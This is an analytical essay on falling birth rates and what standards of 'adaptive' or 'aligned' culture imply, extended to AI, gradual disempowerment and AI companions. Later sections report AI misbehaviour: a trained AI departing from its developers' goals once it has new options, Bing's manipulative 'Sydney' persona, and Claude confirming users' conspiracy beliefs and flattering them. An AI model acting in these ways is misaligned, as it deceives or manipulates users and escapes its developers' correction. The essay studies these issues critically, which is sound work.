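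The fall in birth rates to replacement level did not necessarily reduce average fitness compared with the distant past, but it did compared with the larger families couples could now have. Aitken estimates that women in the distant past had four to six children, at least half of whom died before having children. Couples who have two children, almost all of whom survive, leave about as many descendants. But when most children survive, a couple with six leaves three times as many descendants as a couple with two, so the smaller family is maladaptive by comparison. When birth rates fall below replacement, couples on average do not even replace themselves.

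### What fewer births do for the living

Survival clearly improved over the same period, but fewer births caused only part of the improvement. *The Downside of Fertility* (Goldin, 2025) gives figures for white women in the United States. Around 1870, they had an average of 4.55 births each, and 3.41 of those children lived to age five. By 1920, they had 3.17 births, and 2.88 of the children lived to five. Births per woman fell by 1.38 but surviving children by only 0.53, so most of the fall in births was a fall in the number of children who died before five.

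Clean water and better sewers were a large part of the reason more children survived. Parents who expected to lose children had often had extra ones as insurance, so much of the link between child survival and smaller families came from parents having fewer children once more of them lived. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, give the same warning about studies of high-fertility societies, where children in large families are more likely to die. A death may lead parents to have another baby, which makes large families look more dangerous than they are. There is still good evidence that births very close together endanger children.

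Smaller families and better medical care both reduce a mother's risk of dying in childbirth. If 500 women die for every 100,000 births, a woman who gives birth six times has about a 3 per cent chance of dying from it. With two births and the same care, her risk is 1 per cent. With six births and care that cuts deaths to 50 per 100,000, it is 0.3 per cent. With both changes it is 0.1 per cent. In this example better care reduces the risk more than smaller families do, but where care is poor, avoiding a birth can still save a life. Saifuddin Ahmed and colleagues estimated in 2012 that contraception had prevented about 272,000 maternal deaths in 2008, a year with about 342,000 maternal deaths.

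An experiment in the Matlab district of Bangladesh comes closer to separating the effects of fewer births from those of growing wealth. From 1977, health workers brought contraceptives door to door in about half of 141 villages. The economists Shareen Joshi and T. Paul Schultz found that births fell by about 15 per cent more there than in the other villages. Over the next two decades, women's health and earnings and their children's survival also improved more. General economic growth can't easily explain these differences, since the villages were in the same district. But the health workers also provided care for mothers and children, so smaller families explain only part of the gains.

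Women's schooling and work are as much a cause of small families as a result of them. Goldin argues that births usually fell after women gained education, jobs and reproductive rights. In the United States, control over reproduction also led women to marry later, study longer and plan for careers. These are large gains when judged by a list of capabilities, and they would be gains even if no woman chose to have fewer children.

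Goldin thinks births then fell further because many men did not change as fast as women did. In her model, an educated woman can keep a well-paid job after having a child only if the father is dependable, and she can't tell whether he is until it is too late. If the job pays 10, the alternative pays 6 and half of men are dependable, her expected loss from having a child is 0.5 × 4 = 2. If nine in ten men are dependable, it is 0.4. When the expected loss is high, some women who would like children will decide against having them.

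Pringle (2026), in *Women want 'dads,' not 'duds'*, reports the objection that births have kept falling over the past decade even though American men have done slightly more at home and women slightly less. The changes were tiny, so this doesn't refute the theory. A bigger difficulty is that birth rates have been falling steeply among women with little education, who have less of a career to lose.

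The evidence about parents' life satisfaction is thinner. A 2011 study by Rachel Margolis and Mikko Myrskylä compared people in 86 countries. Among those under thirty, people with more children were less happy, but among those over forty, parents tended to be happier than people without children. However, happier people may be more likely to have children. A 2005 study by Hans-Peter Kohler and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing identical twins in Denmark, who share genes and upbringing. A first child made people happier, while further children made mothers slightly less happy and had no effect on fathers. If this holds more widely, parents lose little satisfaction when families shrink from six children to two, but people who would have liked one child and have none may lose a lot. Comparing country averages can't settle this, because countries differ in too many other ways.

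Some benefits of small families are also competitive. The Uppsala children did better at school than children with more siblings, but children can't all move up the rankings if every family has only one. Goldin mentions that parents in some Asian countries may be in a rat race over higher education. Each couple may then have fewer children to pay for tutoring, which doesn't change a child's rank if all the other children are tutored too.

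For society as a whole, fewer births mean fewer children to support and, later, more old people for each worker. Ronald Lee, Andrew Mason and colleagues weighed these effects in 40 countries in 2014. They found that government budgets would usually do best with fertility well above replacement, because taxpayers support the old. But consumption per person would be highest with fertility somewhat below replacement, since a country whose workforce isn't growing needs to spend less on new equipment and buildings. Moderately low fertility therefore needn't make people poorer, though the results are much less reassuring for fertility as low as South Korea's 0.8 births per woman.

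### The children people want

It is easier to test whether people approve of small families than whether they approve of a whole culture, because people can say how many children they want. The economist Lant Pritchett argued in 1994 that differences in desired family size account for about 90 per cent of the differences in birth rates between countries. On this view, women in high-fertility countries have many children mainly because they want them, and birth rates fell mainly because women wanted fewer.

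Even so, many people have pregnancies they didn't intend or fewer children than they wanted. Jonathan Bearak and colleagues estimated that almost half of all pregnancies between 2015 and 2019 were unintended. In a 14-country survey published by the United Nations Population Fund in 2025, about one adult in three had experienced an unintended pregnancy, either their own or a partner's. Among respondents over fifty, 31 per cent said they had fewer children than they had wanted. Éva Beaujouan and Caroline Berghammer compared how many children women born in the early 1970s had intended, when they were in their early twenties, with how many they later had. In all 20 countries studied, 19 of them European, women had fewer children on average than their generation had intended.

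Averages hide some of these disappointments. Suppose 100 women each want two children. Forty have two, thirty have three and thirty have one. The average is two, but sixty women have missed their target. A government that looked only at the average would conclude that there was no problem. It could make things worse if it restricted contraception to raise the birth rate, since this would add unwanted births without helping the women who wanted more children and couldn't have them.

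People also revise their wishes. Few parents will tell an interviewer that they didn't want their fifth child, and a woman who stayed childless because she never met the right partner may decide by fifty that she never wanted children. Surveys that ask people to look back therefore probably undercount both those who had more children than they wanted and those who had fewer. Asking young people how many children they want has the opposite fault of overcounting, because a woman who says at 22 that she wants three may change her mind for good reasons, such as her experience of raising the first.

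The explanations for falling births raise a harder question about endorsement. If people want two children partly because prestigious people have two, would they still want two once they knew this? Some might not. But the same question applies to someone who wants seven because her aunts kept urging her to have them, and the origin of her preference is no purer.

Coercion fails this standard whether it is meant to lower births or raise them. Goldin notes that many governments tried to lower birth rates in the 1970s and 1980s, but only China reached low levels by state sanctions, and its births had already fallen far before the one-child policy. When Nicolae Ceaușescu abolished legal abortion in Romania, births rose sharply but soon began to fall again, and thousands of women died after illegal abortions.

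### Ageing, shrinking and the Amish

Much of the alarm about low fertility comes from treating 0.8 births per woman and 1.6 as the same situation. At 0.8, 200 people have 80 children, 32 grandchildren and about 13 great-grandchildren. When the 200 are old, each of their children has to support two and a half of them, through taxes or in person, unless immigrants help or people retire later. At 1.6, the 200 have 160 children to share the work, and about 100 great-grandchildren.

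Ageing has already begun nearly everywhere. International Business Times' *Older People Surpass The Young In The World For The First Time* (2026) reports a US Census Bureau finding that the world now has more seniors than young children. In Singapore, 21 per cent of people are over 65, and the government has committed nearly 5.5 billion US dollars to marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial year. Singapore is in no immediate danger as a state, but it may have to rely more and more on people born elsewhere.

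The fall in birth rates to replacement level did not threaten any large population, because numbers kept rising for decades. Birth rates below replacement would end a large population only if they lasted for many generations. Traditions can be in more danger than populations. A language with 2,000 speakers may lose its last school when its families have one child each, even though the people themselves are doing well.

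Meanwhile, some groups are growing fast. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania counted about 178,000 Amish in 2000 and about 400,000 in 2024, so their numbers double roughly every twenty years. They have large families, and at least about 85 per cent of their children join the church. Colleran says that isolation helps keep ideas about family size stable among the Old Order Anabaptists, who include the Amish. The Amish are close to the case in Kolk and colleagues' models in which children reliably inherit their parents' preferences.

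If the Amish kept doubling at this rate, they would outnumber the world's present population in just under 300 years. They almost certainly won't, since farmland is limited and more of them already work in trades. The Hutterites, who averaged about ten children in the mid-twentieth century, now have far fewer. But Amish growth shows why the survival of humanity is a different matter from the survival of today's majority cultures. Even if low fertility eliminated secular city-dwellers, groups like the Amish could repopulate the world. Their growth is only weak evidence that they live well, since ending school at fourteen makes it harder for members to leave.

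### The case for more people

In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that the world should want its population to level off instead of shrinking without end. The title refers to a graph of the human population over many thousands of years, on which the present looks like a spike. According to *Long-term population projections* (2024), which both men worked on, if fertility never rises back towards replacement, the population would exceed 2 billion for only about 400 years, and four-fifths of all human births, past and future, would already have happened.

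Demographers estimate that roughly 120 billion people have been born so far. If that is four-fifths of everyone who will ever be born, about 30 billion are still to come. A steady population of ten billion people who lived to eighty would have that many births in 240 years.

Spears and Geruso give several reasons to care about falling birth rates. People invent things that everyone can use, and a large population can support specialised goods, such as a drug for a rare disease, that a small one can't. If each generation is three-quarters the size of the last and produces ideas in proportion to its numbers, all future generations together will produce only three times as many ideas as the present one. They also think it is good in itself that more people get to live good lives. In an earlier chapter, *With a Whimper* (2023), they add that a small population would be more vulnerable to extinction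 from a threat that a larger one could survive.

They reject coercion and support women's right not to have children. They want societies to make parenthood easier, and admit that nobody yet knows how to bring birth rates back to two children per woman. They also deny that depopulation would solve climate change, because the population will not fall much for decades and emissions have to fall sooner. This is a good argument about the climate but a weaker one about wildlife and land, which a smaller population might spare for centuries.

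Some critics doubt the forecast, since no one can know what people will want in 2300, and groups like the Amish may raise average fertility again. The economist David Weil argued in 2024 that replacement fertility is neither natural nor optimal nor likely. A slowly shrinking population can live well for a long time, and there is no special reason to keep it at its current size.

Others reject the claim about future lives. On a person-affecting view, only the effects on people who will exist anyway can count against small families. Those who want the greatest total welfare can accept the claim, but they may have to go further than Spears and Geruso, since they would often have to prefer a growing population to a stable one. Those who care about average welfare need to know whether people would live better in a smaller population, and the arguments about inventions and land support opposite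 answers.

Keeping the population stable also conflicts with endorsement, and making parenthood easier may not remove the conflict. If couples had all the help they wanted and still chose 1.6 children on average, a stable population would require some people to have children they would rather not have. Spears and Geruso can hope that a better life for parents would change what people want. Since so many people now have fewer children than they wanted, helping parents would be worthwhile even if it never brought the average back to two.

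### Verdicts on the two falls

| Standard | Fall to replacement | Evidence | Fall below replacement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic fitness | Bad compared with having more children, though couples still replaced themselves | Strong | Bad; couples no longer replace themselves | Strong |
| Subjective well-being | Probably neutral or good for parents | Weak | Good for those who didn't want children, bad for those who did | Weak |
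| Goods and capabilities | Good, especially for mothers' health, though medicine and wealth did much of the work | Strong on the gains, moderate on their cause | Mixed; more freedom for women, but harder to care for the old where fertility is very low | Moderate |
| Reflective endorsement | Good where people chose it, bad where governments forced it | Moderate | Mixed; many people avoid unwanted births, but many have fewer children than they wanted | Moderate |
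| Survival of the population | No threat | Strong | Bad only if it lasts for many generations | Strong on the arithmetic, weak on how long it will last |
| Survival of a tradition | Little threat to large traditions | Moderate | Bad for small traditions that recruit few outsiders | Moderate |
| Total welfare, future people included | Unclear; fewer lives, but better ones | Weak | Probably bad if future lives are good and low fertility lasts | Weak |
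| Average welfare, future people included | Probably good | Moderate | Unclear; depends on how numbers affect living standards | Weak |

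## Which standard do warnings about AI and culture rely on?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks falling birth rates are the clearest sign that modern culture has gone wrong. Other writers fear that AI systems will take over much of the writing, advising and befriending that people now do for one another, and that culture will serve people less well once it can spread without them. In these warnings, words such as "aligned" and "maladaptive" refer to several standards, and some writers change standards partway through an argument.

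### What *Gradual Disempowerment* means by alignment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling against them. Economies, states and cultures now give people much of what they want, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers, soldiers, officials and audiences. If AI takes over those roles, people will lose much of the influence that came from being needed.

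In their paper's first footnote, Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, "individually or collectively". They add that they are not judging whether present societies are ethical or just. By this definition, a society could be well aligned even if most of its members wanted to keep a minority poor and succeeded.

In their section on culture, however, they write mainly about welfare and flourishing, but also about communities that fail in competition and "maladaptive cultural drift". Their abstract originally referred to human interests, but the version they published later that year, *Position* (2025), refers to human preferences. Interests and preferences can conflict. For example, a teenager may prefer to watch videos until three in the morning although it is in her interest to sleep.

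Kulveit and colleagues concede in their fourth footnote that culture shapes what people want. For example, the modern Western idea that freedom and individuality are central to a good life would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier peoples. They reply that we can still study how cultural patterns affect people's welfare. We can, but only by giving up the definition in their first footnote. If AI systems taught people to want exactly what the systems provided, culture would satisfy human wants perfectly. Anyone who thinks something would have gone wrong needs a standard other than present wants, such as an objective list or reflective endorsement.

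### How needing human carriers limits harm

The argument about culture has five steps:

1. A cultural variant disappears unless people learn it and pass it on.
2. Variants that help their carriers, such as recipes or ways of settling quarrels, often spread because the communities that have them do well.
3. Harmful variants spread too, but the worst of them disappear when their carriers' communities lose out to others.
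4. AI systems may become able to create variants, pass them on and choose among them without people.
5. Variants that harm people could then last longer and do more damage.

Steps 1 and 4 describe how culture spreads, so someone can accept them without a view about what is good for people. Steps 2 and 3 depend on group survival, while step 5 is about welfare. The argument therefore also has to assume that the things that destroy communities are also what make their members' lives go badly. This is often true of famine and endless feuding. But Sparta lasted for centuries while most of the people under its rule lived in servitude, so a culture can do a great deal of harm before its community fails. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the protection was always imperfect. They compare it with natural selection, which often favours healthy, well-fed animals although it doesn't select for welfare.

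None of the five steps uses what people want as the standard. Kulveit and colleagues introduce this standard separately, when they point out that people also steer culture deliberately, through schools, criticism and decisions about what to publish.

Competition between communities is a slow safeguard, since at the rates recorded in New Guinea it would take centuries to spread a useful custom. A variant can also die out simply because it runs out of carriers, and AI could change this much sooner. Suppose that a variant's carriers have 40 per cent fewer children than they need to replace themselves, that all their children keep it, and that every five carriers convert one outsider. The number of carriers then multiplies in each generation by

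(1 − 0.4) × 1 + 0.2 = 0.8

A thousand carriers become 800, then 640, and after twenty generations only about 12 are left. If AI systems persuade 1,000 new people in every generation, however few carriers remain, the number of carriers settles where losses equal recruits, at 1,000 / (1 − 0.8) = 5,000, and the variant never dies out. Even if carriers had no children and converted nobody, each generation would still include the 1,000 people persuaded by AI systems.

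The calculation gives the same result whether the variant is a murderous ideology or the rule of a contented order of hermits, so it shows that a limit on harm has gone but not that harm will follow. It also assumes that the AI systems keep recruiting regardless of what happens to the recruits. While companies run these systems for paying customers, an ideology that ruins the customers will also cost the companies money. The danger is greatest later, when AI systems no longer depend on people for income or upkeep.

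Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of a variant that machines help to spread. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and developers trained later models on text that included these reports. Other companies' models can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney has done little harm, and it owed its fame to human readers, so people and machines spread it together.

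The paper also warns that AI could speed up cultural change even if people remain the audience. A system that tests thousands of versions of a message could find the most persuasive one long before anyone learns to resist it. This warning relies on the difference between what attracts people and what is good for them, not on group survival.

### Hanson's argument about cultural drift

In *Maladaptive Culture* (2024), Hanson distinguishes culture that people can easily test from culture they can't. Someone who wants to catch more fish can copy whichever neighbours catch the most. It is much harder to see which norms about marriage or status work best, so people tend to copy the norms of those who seem successful overall. They also punish anyone who departs from a shared norm, which makes it hard to try a new one alone. Hanson concludes that such norms improve mainly through competition between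 whole cultures, some of which fail.

Hanson thinks this process has broken down. In a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he says states crushed hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures into a few hundred national ones, which then gave way to a single elite culture shared across the world. Because people are now healthy, rich and mostly at peace, cultures rarely die. Meanwhile, activists win prestige by changing norms, so norms change quickly and almost nothing weeds out the bad changes. He doesn't extend this complaint to technology or business, where individuals and firms can still try new things and copy what works.

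Hanson's main evidence is the worldwide fall in birth rates. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, he calls it the clearest example of a maladaptive cultural trend, because healthy species don't decline in times of plenty and peace. He offers two explanations. Habits that used to raise fitness may misfire in modern conditions, for example because people have contraception or because pensions replace children as support in old age. Weaker competition between cultures would also slow the correction of such misfirings. Hanson asked five AI language models how much slower correction would be, and their median answer was a factor of about 5.5. A misfiring that cultures would once have corrected in 50 years would now last about 275. This number is a guess, because nobody has measured how quickly past cultures corrected their misfirings.

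Low birth rates are good evidence that average fitness has fallen, but much weaker evidence that a lack of competition between cultures is the cause. A reader of *Maladaptive Culture* points out that births also fell in Japan, although the Japanese didn't have fewer children just to copy the West, and suggests economic causes instead, such as women's higher earning power. If many separate cultures had drifted at random, some should also have drifted towards larger families. Hanson can answer that there is now only one dominant culture, and it happened to drift towards smaller families. But the fall in births would then be a single case, which can't show that culture generally gets worse when competition weakens.

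Hanson expects the population to shrink, innovation to stop within about 50 to 100 years, and insular religious groups such as the Amish to build the next civilisation over several centuries. Boyd, who with Richerson developed much of the theory Hanson draws on, is less worried. In an interview quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he says that research institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size, and that ten billion is a lot of people, though he would worry more if there were only 100,000.

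### Why should adaptive mean good?

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view the drift is a problem. If the Amish replace today's liberal societies by having more children, selection between cultures is working as Hanson says it should. Yet he regards this as a serious loss, because the world would become less liberal and much of what people have created would disappear.

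Hanson replied that we value things about our culture that a very different successor would discard. He says Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to prevent its fall and replacement by a Christian one. This is a reasonable answer, but it changes the standard from fitness to the survival of a tradition that its carriers endorse, with fitness only a means to that survival. People who want their grandchildren to live in a liberal society have reason to worry if liberals have few children and can't persuade other people's children to join them. Someone who would be content with an Amish future has much less reason to worry, and *Considerations on Cultural Drift* reports roughly this view as its initial reaction.

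*Considerations on Cultural Drift* also suggests that Hanson's reasoning may be circular. He wants to protect parts of modern culture from selection, but he blames modern culture's troubles on a lack of selection. He could answer this objection by showing that people can keep what they value, such as free inquiry, and change only the norms that lower birth rates. It is uncertain whether they can, because women's education and freedom have both contributed to smaller families and are among the things many people value most.

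Kulveit and colleagues cite Hanson in support, but they describe his argument as being about the loss of feedback that favoured cultural variants promoting human welfare. That description is closer to their own worry than to his evidence, which is a fall in births. Falling births show that people are leaving fewer descendants, but it would take a further argument to show that they are living worse.

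The two warnings differ most over AI. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson says he has become slightly more optimistic. He hopes that if AI with roughly human abilities arrives before civilisation declines, people will let markets shape the culture of AI systems, though they would object to markets taking over human marriage or schooling. Competition would then select more adaptive AI cultures. He thinks this could fail if people love AI systems so much that they protect them from market pressure, or fear them so much that they pass laws tying them to human culture.

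Kulveit and colleagues see an AI culture that evolves under competition without having to suit people as close to the disaster they warn about. One of Hanson's readers makes the same objection, asking why anyone would want AI cultures to become more adaptive when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. In Hanson's proposal, a culture seems to count as "adaptive" if the AI systems that have it make more money and so multiply. That might keep innovation and economic growth going, but it wouldn't necessarily give people more descendants or better lives.

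### Contraception and the training of AI

Contraception also appears in a debate about whether developers can control what AI systems pursue. Developers train a system by repeatedly adjusting it so that its behaviour earns a higher score. Natural selection shaped our ancestors in a somewhat similar way, with genetic fitness as the score. But people came to want sex and status rather than fitness itself, and many now use contraceptives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, used this comparison in *AGI Ruin* (2022) to argue that training a system towards a goal doesn't ensure that it will pursue that goal. An AI system might do what its developers want during training and then stop doing so when it has new options.

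Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI, replied in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023) that humans are a great success by the measure of evolutionary fitness. There are more than eight billion people, compared with a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. If the desires that selection gave people had been badly matched to fitness, it is hard to see how our species could have become so numerous.

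The reply has some force, because imperfectly matched desires can work well for a very long time. But selection favours genes that leave more copies than rival genes, and the size of a species doesn't measure that. People who cared about fitness itself would behave very differently. Healthy men would compete to donate sperm, for example, and few couples would stop at one child if they could raise five. Past growth also doesn't show what will happen now that most people live in countries with birth rates below replacement.

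Both sides use fitness as the benchmark because selection rewarded it, and neither has to claim that fitness is good for people. The comparison puts people in the position of the AI system and natural selection in the position of the developer. A woman who takes the pill to finish her degree departs from what selection rewarded, and she may be much better off for it. Natural selection has no interests that her choice could harm, but developers and the public do have interests, so a similar departure by an AI system could be harmful.

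The example of contraception can therefore support a worry about AI even if there is nothing wrong with using it. A population of eight billion would count as a success by this benchmark even if most people were miserable. The benchmark is also misleading for early farmers, who probably had more descendants than foragers but worse health.

The comparison is also a limited guide to AI. Developers can examine a system, notice that it pursues the wrong thing and retrain it, whereas natural selection involves no planning or deliberate change of method.

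### AI companions

People already use AI for company, so the standards can be applied to a change that is under way. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a survey by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. About 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who used AI as a companion also had such a friendship.

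Nobody yet knows how AI companions affect genetic fitness, because these surveys don't follow people long enough to count their children. A man who spends his evenings with an AI girlfriend may never look for a human partner. Another may get over his shyness by practising on a chatbot, and have more children than he otherwise would have.

The evidence on well-being is better but still mixed. In the Gallup survey, people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, though the researchers stress that lonely people may be more likely to turn to AI. A study in *Psychological Science*, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year to see which came first. According to Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, the study found that people who used social chatbots more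 tended to become lonelier later, and that lonelier people tended to use them more later. Moen also reports that in short experiments, a session with an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person.

Both findings can be true, since something can relieve loneliness for an evening and make it worse over a year. But the year-long study didn't assign people to use chatbots, so something else, such as a divorce, might have increased both chatbot use and loneliness. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) overstates the evidence with its headline that talking to a chatbot will just make readers lonelier.

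Ratings of AI companions raise the same difficulty as ratings of life. Gault reports that almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high-quality, but only 12 per cent of the Poles did. The companions may suit Australians better, or Australians may give higher ratings in general. The young people also rated scrolling through online content as nearly as helpful against loneliness as spending time with someone in person. Yet those with strong in-person friendships were lonely less often, which suggests that people's sense of what helps in the moment is a poor guide to what prevents loneliness.

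The relevant capability on Nussbaum's list is affiliation. An AI companion reduces it only by displacing human friends or weakening the skills needed to make them. There is little sign of either so far among most of the young people in the survey. Those with no friends of any kind are a greater concern. They were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family, and the link remained strong after the researchers allowed for country, age, gender and relationships with parents. A chatbot might give such a teenager some comfort, but she would still lack people she could rely on. She could even be worse off if it made her teachers and neighbours less likely to notice her loneliness.

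Users' preferences suggest that most see AI as an addition to human company. A survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI. Among these users, 59 per cent would rather talk with friends or family, 27 per cent value both kinds of conversation equally, and 11 per cent prefer their AI companion. The 38 per cent who don't prefer people may have thought carefully about their choice, or they may have stopped wanting friendships they found hard to get. To find out, researchers would need to ask whether they would still choose the AI if human company were easy to find.

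According to Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026), almost half of young adults in six large economies think AI romance will make people happier over the next decade, compared with a quarter of people aged 55 and over. Neither group's opinion is strong evidence, because most of the change they were asked to judge has not happened yet.

AI companions could threaten the survival of a population only by lowering births for generations. They could affect traditions much sooner. A boy who asks a chatbot how to cook his grandmother's stew may get a good recipe but miss the stories she tells as she cooks and the language she tells them in. She also loses his company. Surveys of users leave out people like her and the friends whom users stop calling.

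### Do people approve of being disempowered?

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper calls people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The first test depends on the facts, whatever the person thinks, while the other two are close to reflective endorsement.

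A conversation rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mostly looked for the potential for disempowerment. An AI model sorted the conversations by severity. In severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that they were the target of a conspiracy, or wrote messages to a romantic interest for a user who seemed to send them word for word and returned each time for the next instruction. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations (about one in 1,300). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

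The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was true of distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions.

The pattern changed when there were signs that disempowerment had actually happened. Approval was still above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own. Some of these users immediately regretted sending messages that Claude wrote, and one summary quotes them as saying "It wasn't me."

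Part of this difference comes from the method, because the researchers often recognised such cases by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation will rate it badly. The contrast is still useful, because people can disapprove of a harm once they notice it, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy doesn't see this as a harm and may be grateful. Approval is weakest as evidence when the problem itself keeps people from noticing it, as with the widows who seldom reported poor health.

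The ratings don't prove that users like being disempowered, because users may have liked getting a direct answer or having someone to talk to during a crisis. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the results might reflect a lasting human desire to defer. Deferring isn't always a mistake. Patients, for example, often do well to trust their doctors.

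Which option people approve of more can depend on when they are asked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant can either write a difficult message for users or first ask them what they want to say. Of every 100 users, 85 approve of the ready-made message and 80 approve of the questions. If ten of the 85 later regret sending the message and the 80 don't change their minds, asking questions is better, by 80 to 75. A company that trained its assistant on immediate ratings would choose the ready-made message.

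Training on ratings can also reward flattery, though developers can avoid this. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. People often have strong hopes about these subjects and few ways to check the answers. However, Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to predict which answers people will prefer, and found that selecting answers with it did not change the rate of disempowering replies much.

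These results are a problem for the definition of alignment in *Gradual Disempowerment*. If "what humans want" means what they approve of at the time, a chatbot that confirms a man's delusions is well aligned with him. The definition works better if it refers to what he would want with accurate beliefs and time to reflect, but that is much harder to measure than his approval.

### Losing influence while living well

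Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence on culture by measuring, for example, how much widely read or watched material people and AI systems each create. A country could do badly on this measure even if its people were healthy, happy and fond of what AI systems made for them. Whether they would have lost anything depends on whether influence matters apart from what it achieves.

In discussing the economy, Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if quality of life never fell below today's level, people would suffer an enormous loss of potential because they could no longer direct resources towards ends they had chosen. Nussbaum could agree, since her list of capabilities includes planning one's own life and taking part in politics. Sen could too, since he thought that a woman ordered to go out for the evening lost some freedom even if she had already decided to go.

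They are more cautious about culture. They say that a future in which AI makes most stories, lessons and entertainment for people is not obviously bad in itself, but that people would find it harder to correct a culture that became harmful. To see how much this could matter, suppose a good culture has a one in ten chance of turning harmful in each generation. If people can always correct it by the next generation, they will live under a harmful culture about one generation in eleven. If they can never correct it, the chance that the culture is still good after ten generations is about 35 per cent (0.9^10). So even for someone who thinks only welfare matters, high welfare today is no reason to stop caring about influence.

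Others can deny that the loss is a harm in itself. A hedonist will see nothing to regret if lives go well and keep going well. Most people have never had much influence over their culture. A medieval peasant didn't choose her language, her religion or the rules of marriage, and in a country of 300 million people one person's tastes barely affect which songs become popular. Sharma and colleagues also accept that losing a skill need not disempower anyone. A sailor who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars still gets where he wants to go.

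The comparison with the peasant leaves out the power peasants had as a group. She had little influence alone, but no song or rule could last unless people like her were willing to learn and repeat it. Together they could let a custom die just by losing interest in it. If AI systems made and spread culture for one another, people could lose this power even if each of them kept all the personal freedom they have now.

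Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future with the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence in the states around them. The comparison shows that a culture can flourish while being marginal, but it can't show that lost influence is harmful in itself, because these peoples also lost land and had their children taken to residential schools.

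People can also lose influence by following advice that is good in each case. A reader commenting on *disempowerment patterns in real world ai usage*, a summary of the Claude study, asks how researchers should score a chatbot that gives good advice but slowly weakens people's habit of deciding for themselves. A hedonist would add up the results of the decisions, while someone who values practical reason would count the weakened habit as a loss even if every decision turned out well.

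People might also decide, after careful thought, to leave most of culture to AI and spend their time on their families and gardens. Under the standard of reflective endorsement, there is no reason to overrule them, as long as they could change their minds later. But if AI systems had taught them to believe that AI makes better culture than people do, their agreement would fail Williams's test, because the power they were accepting would have produced their acceptance.
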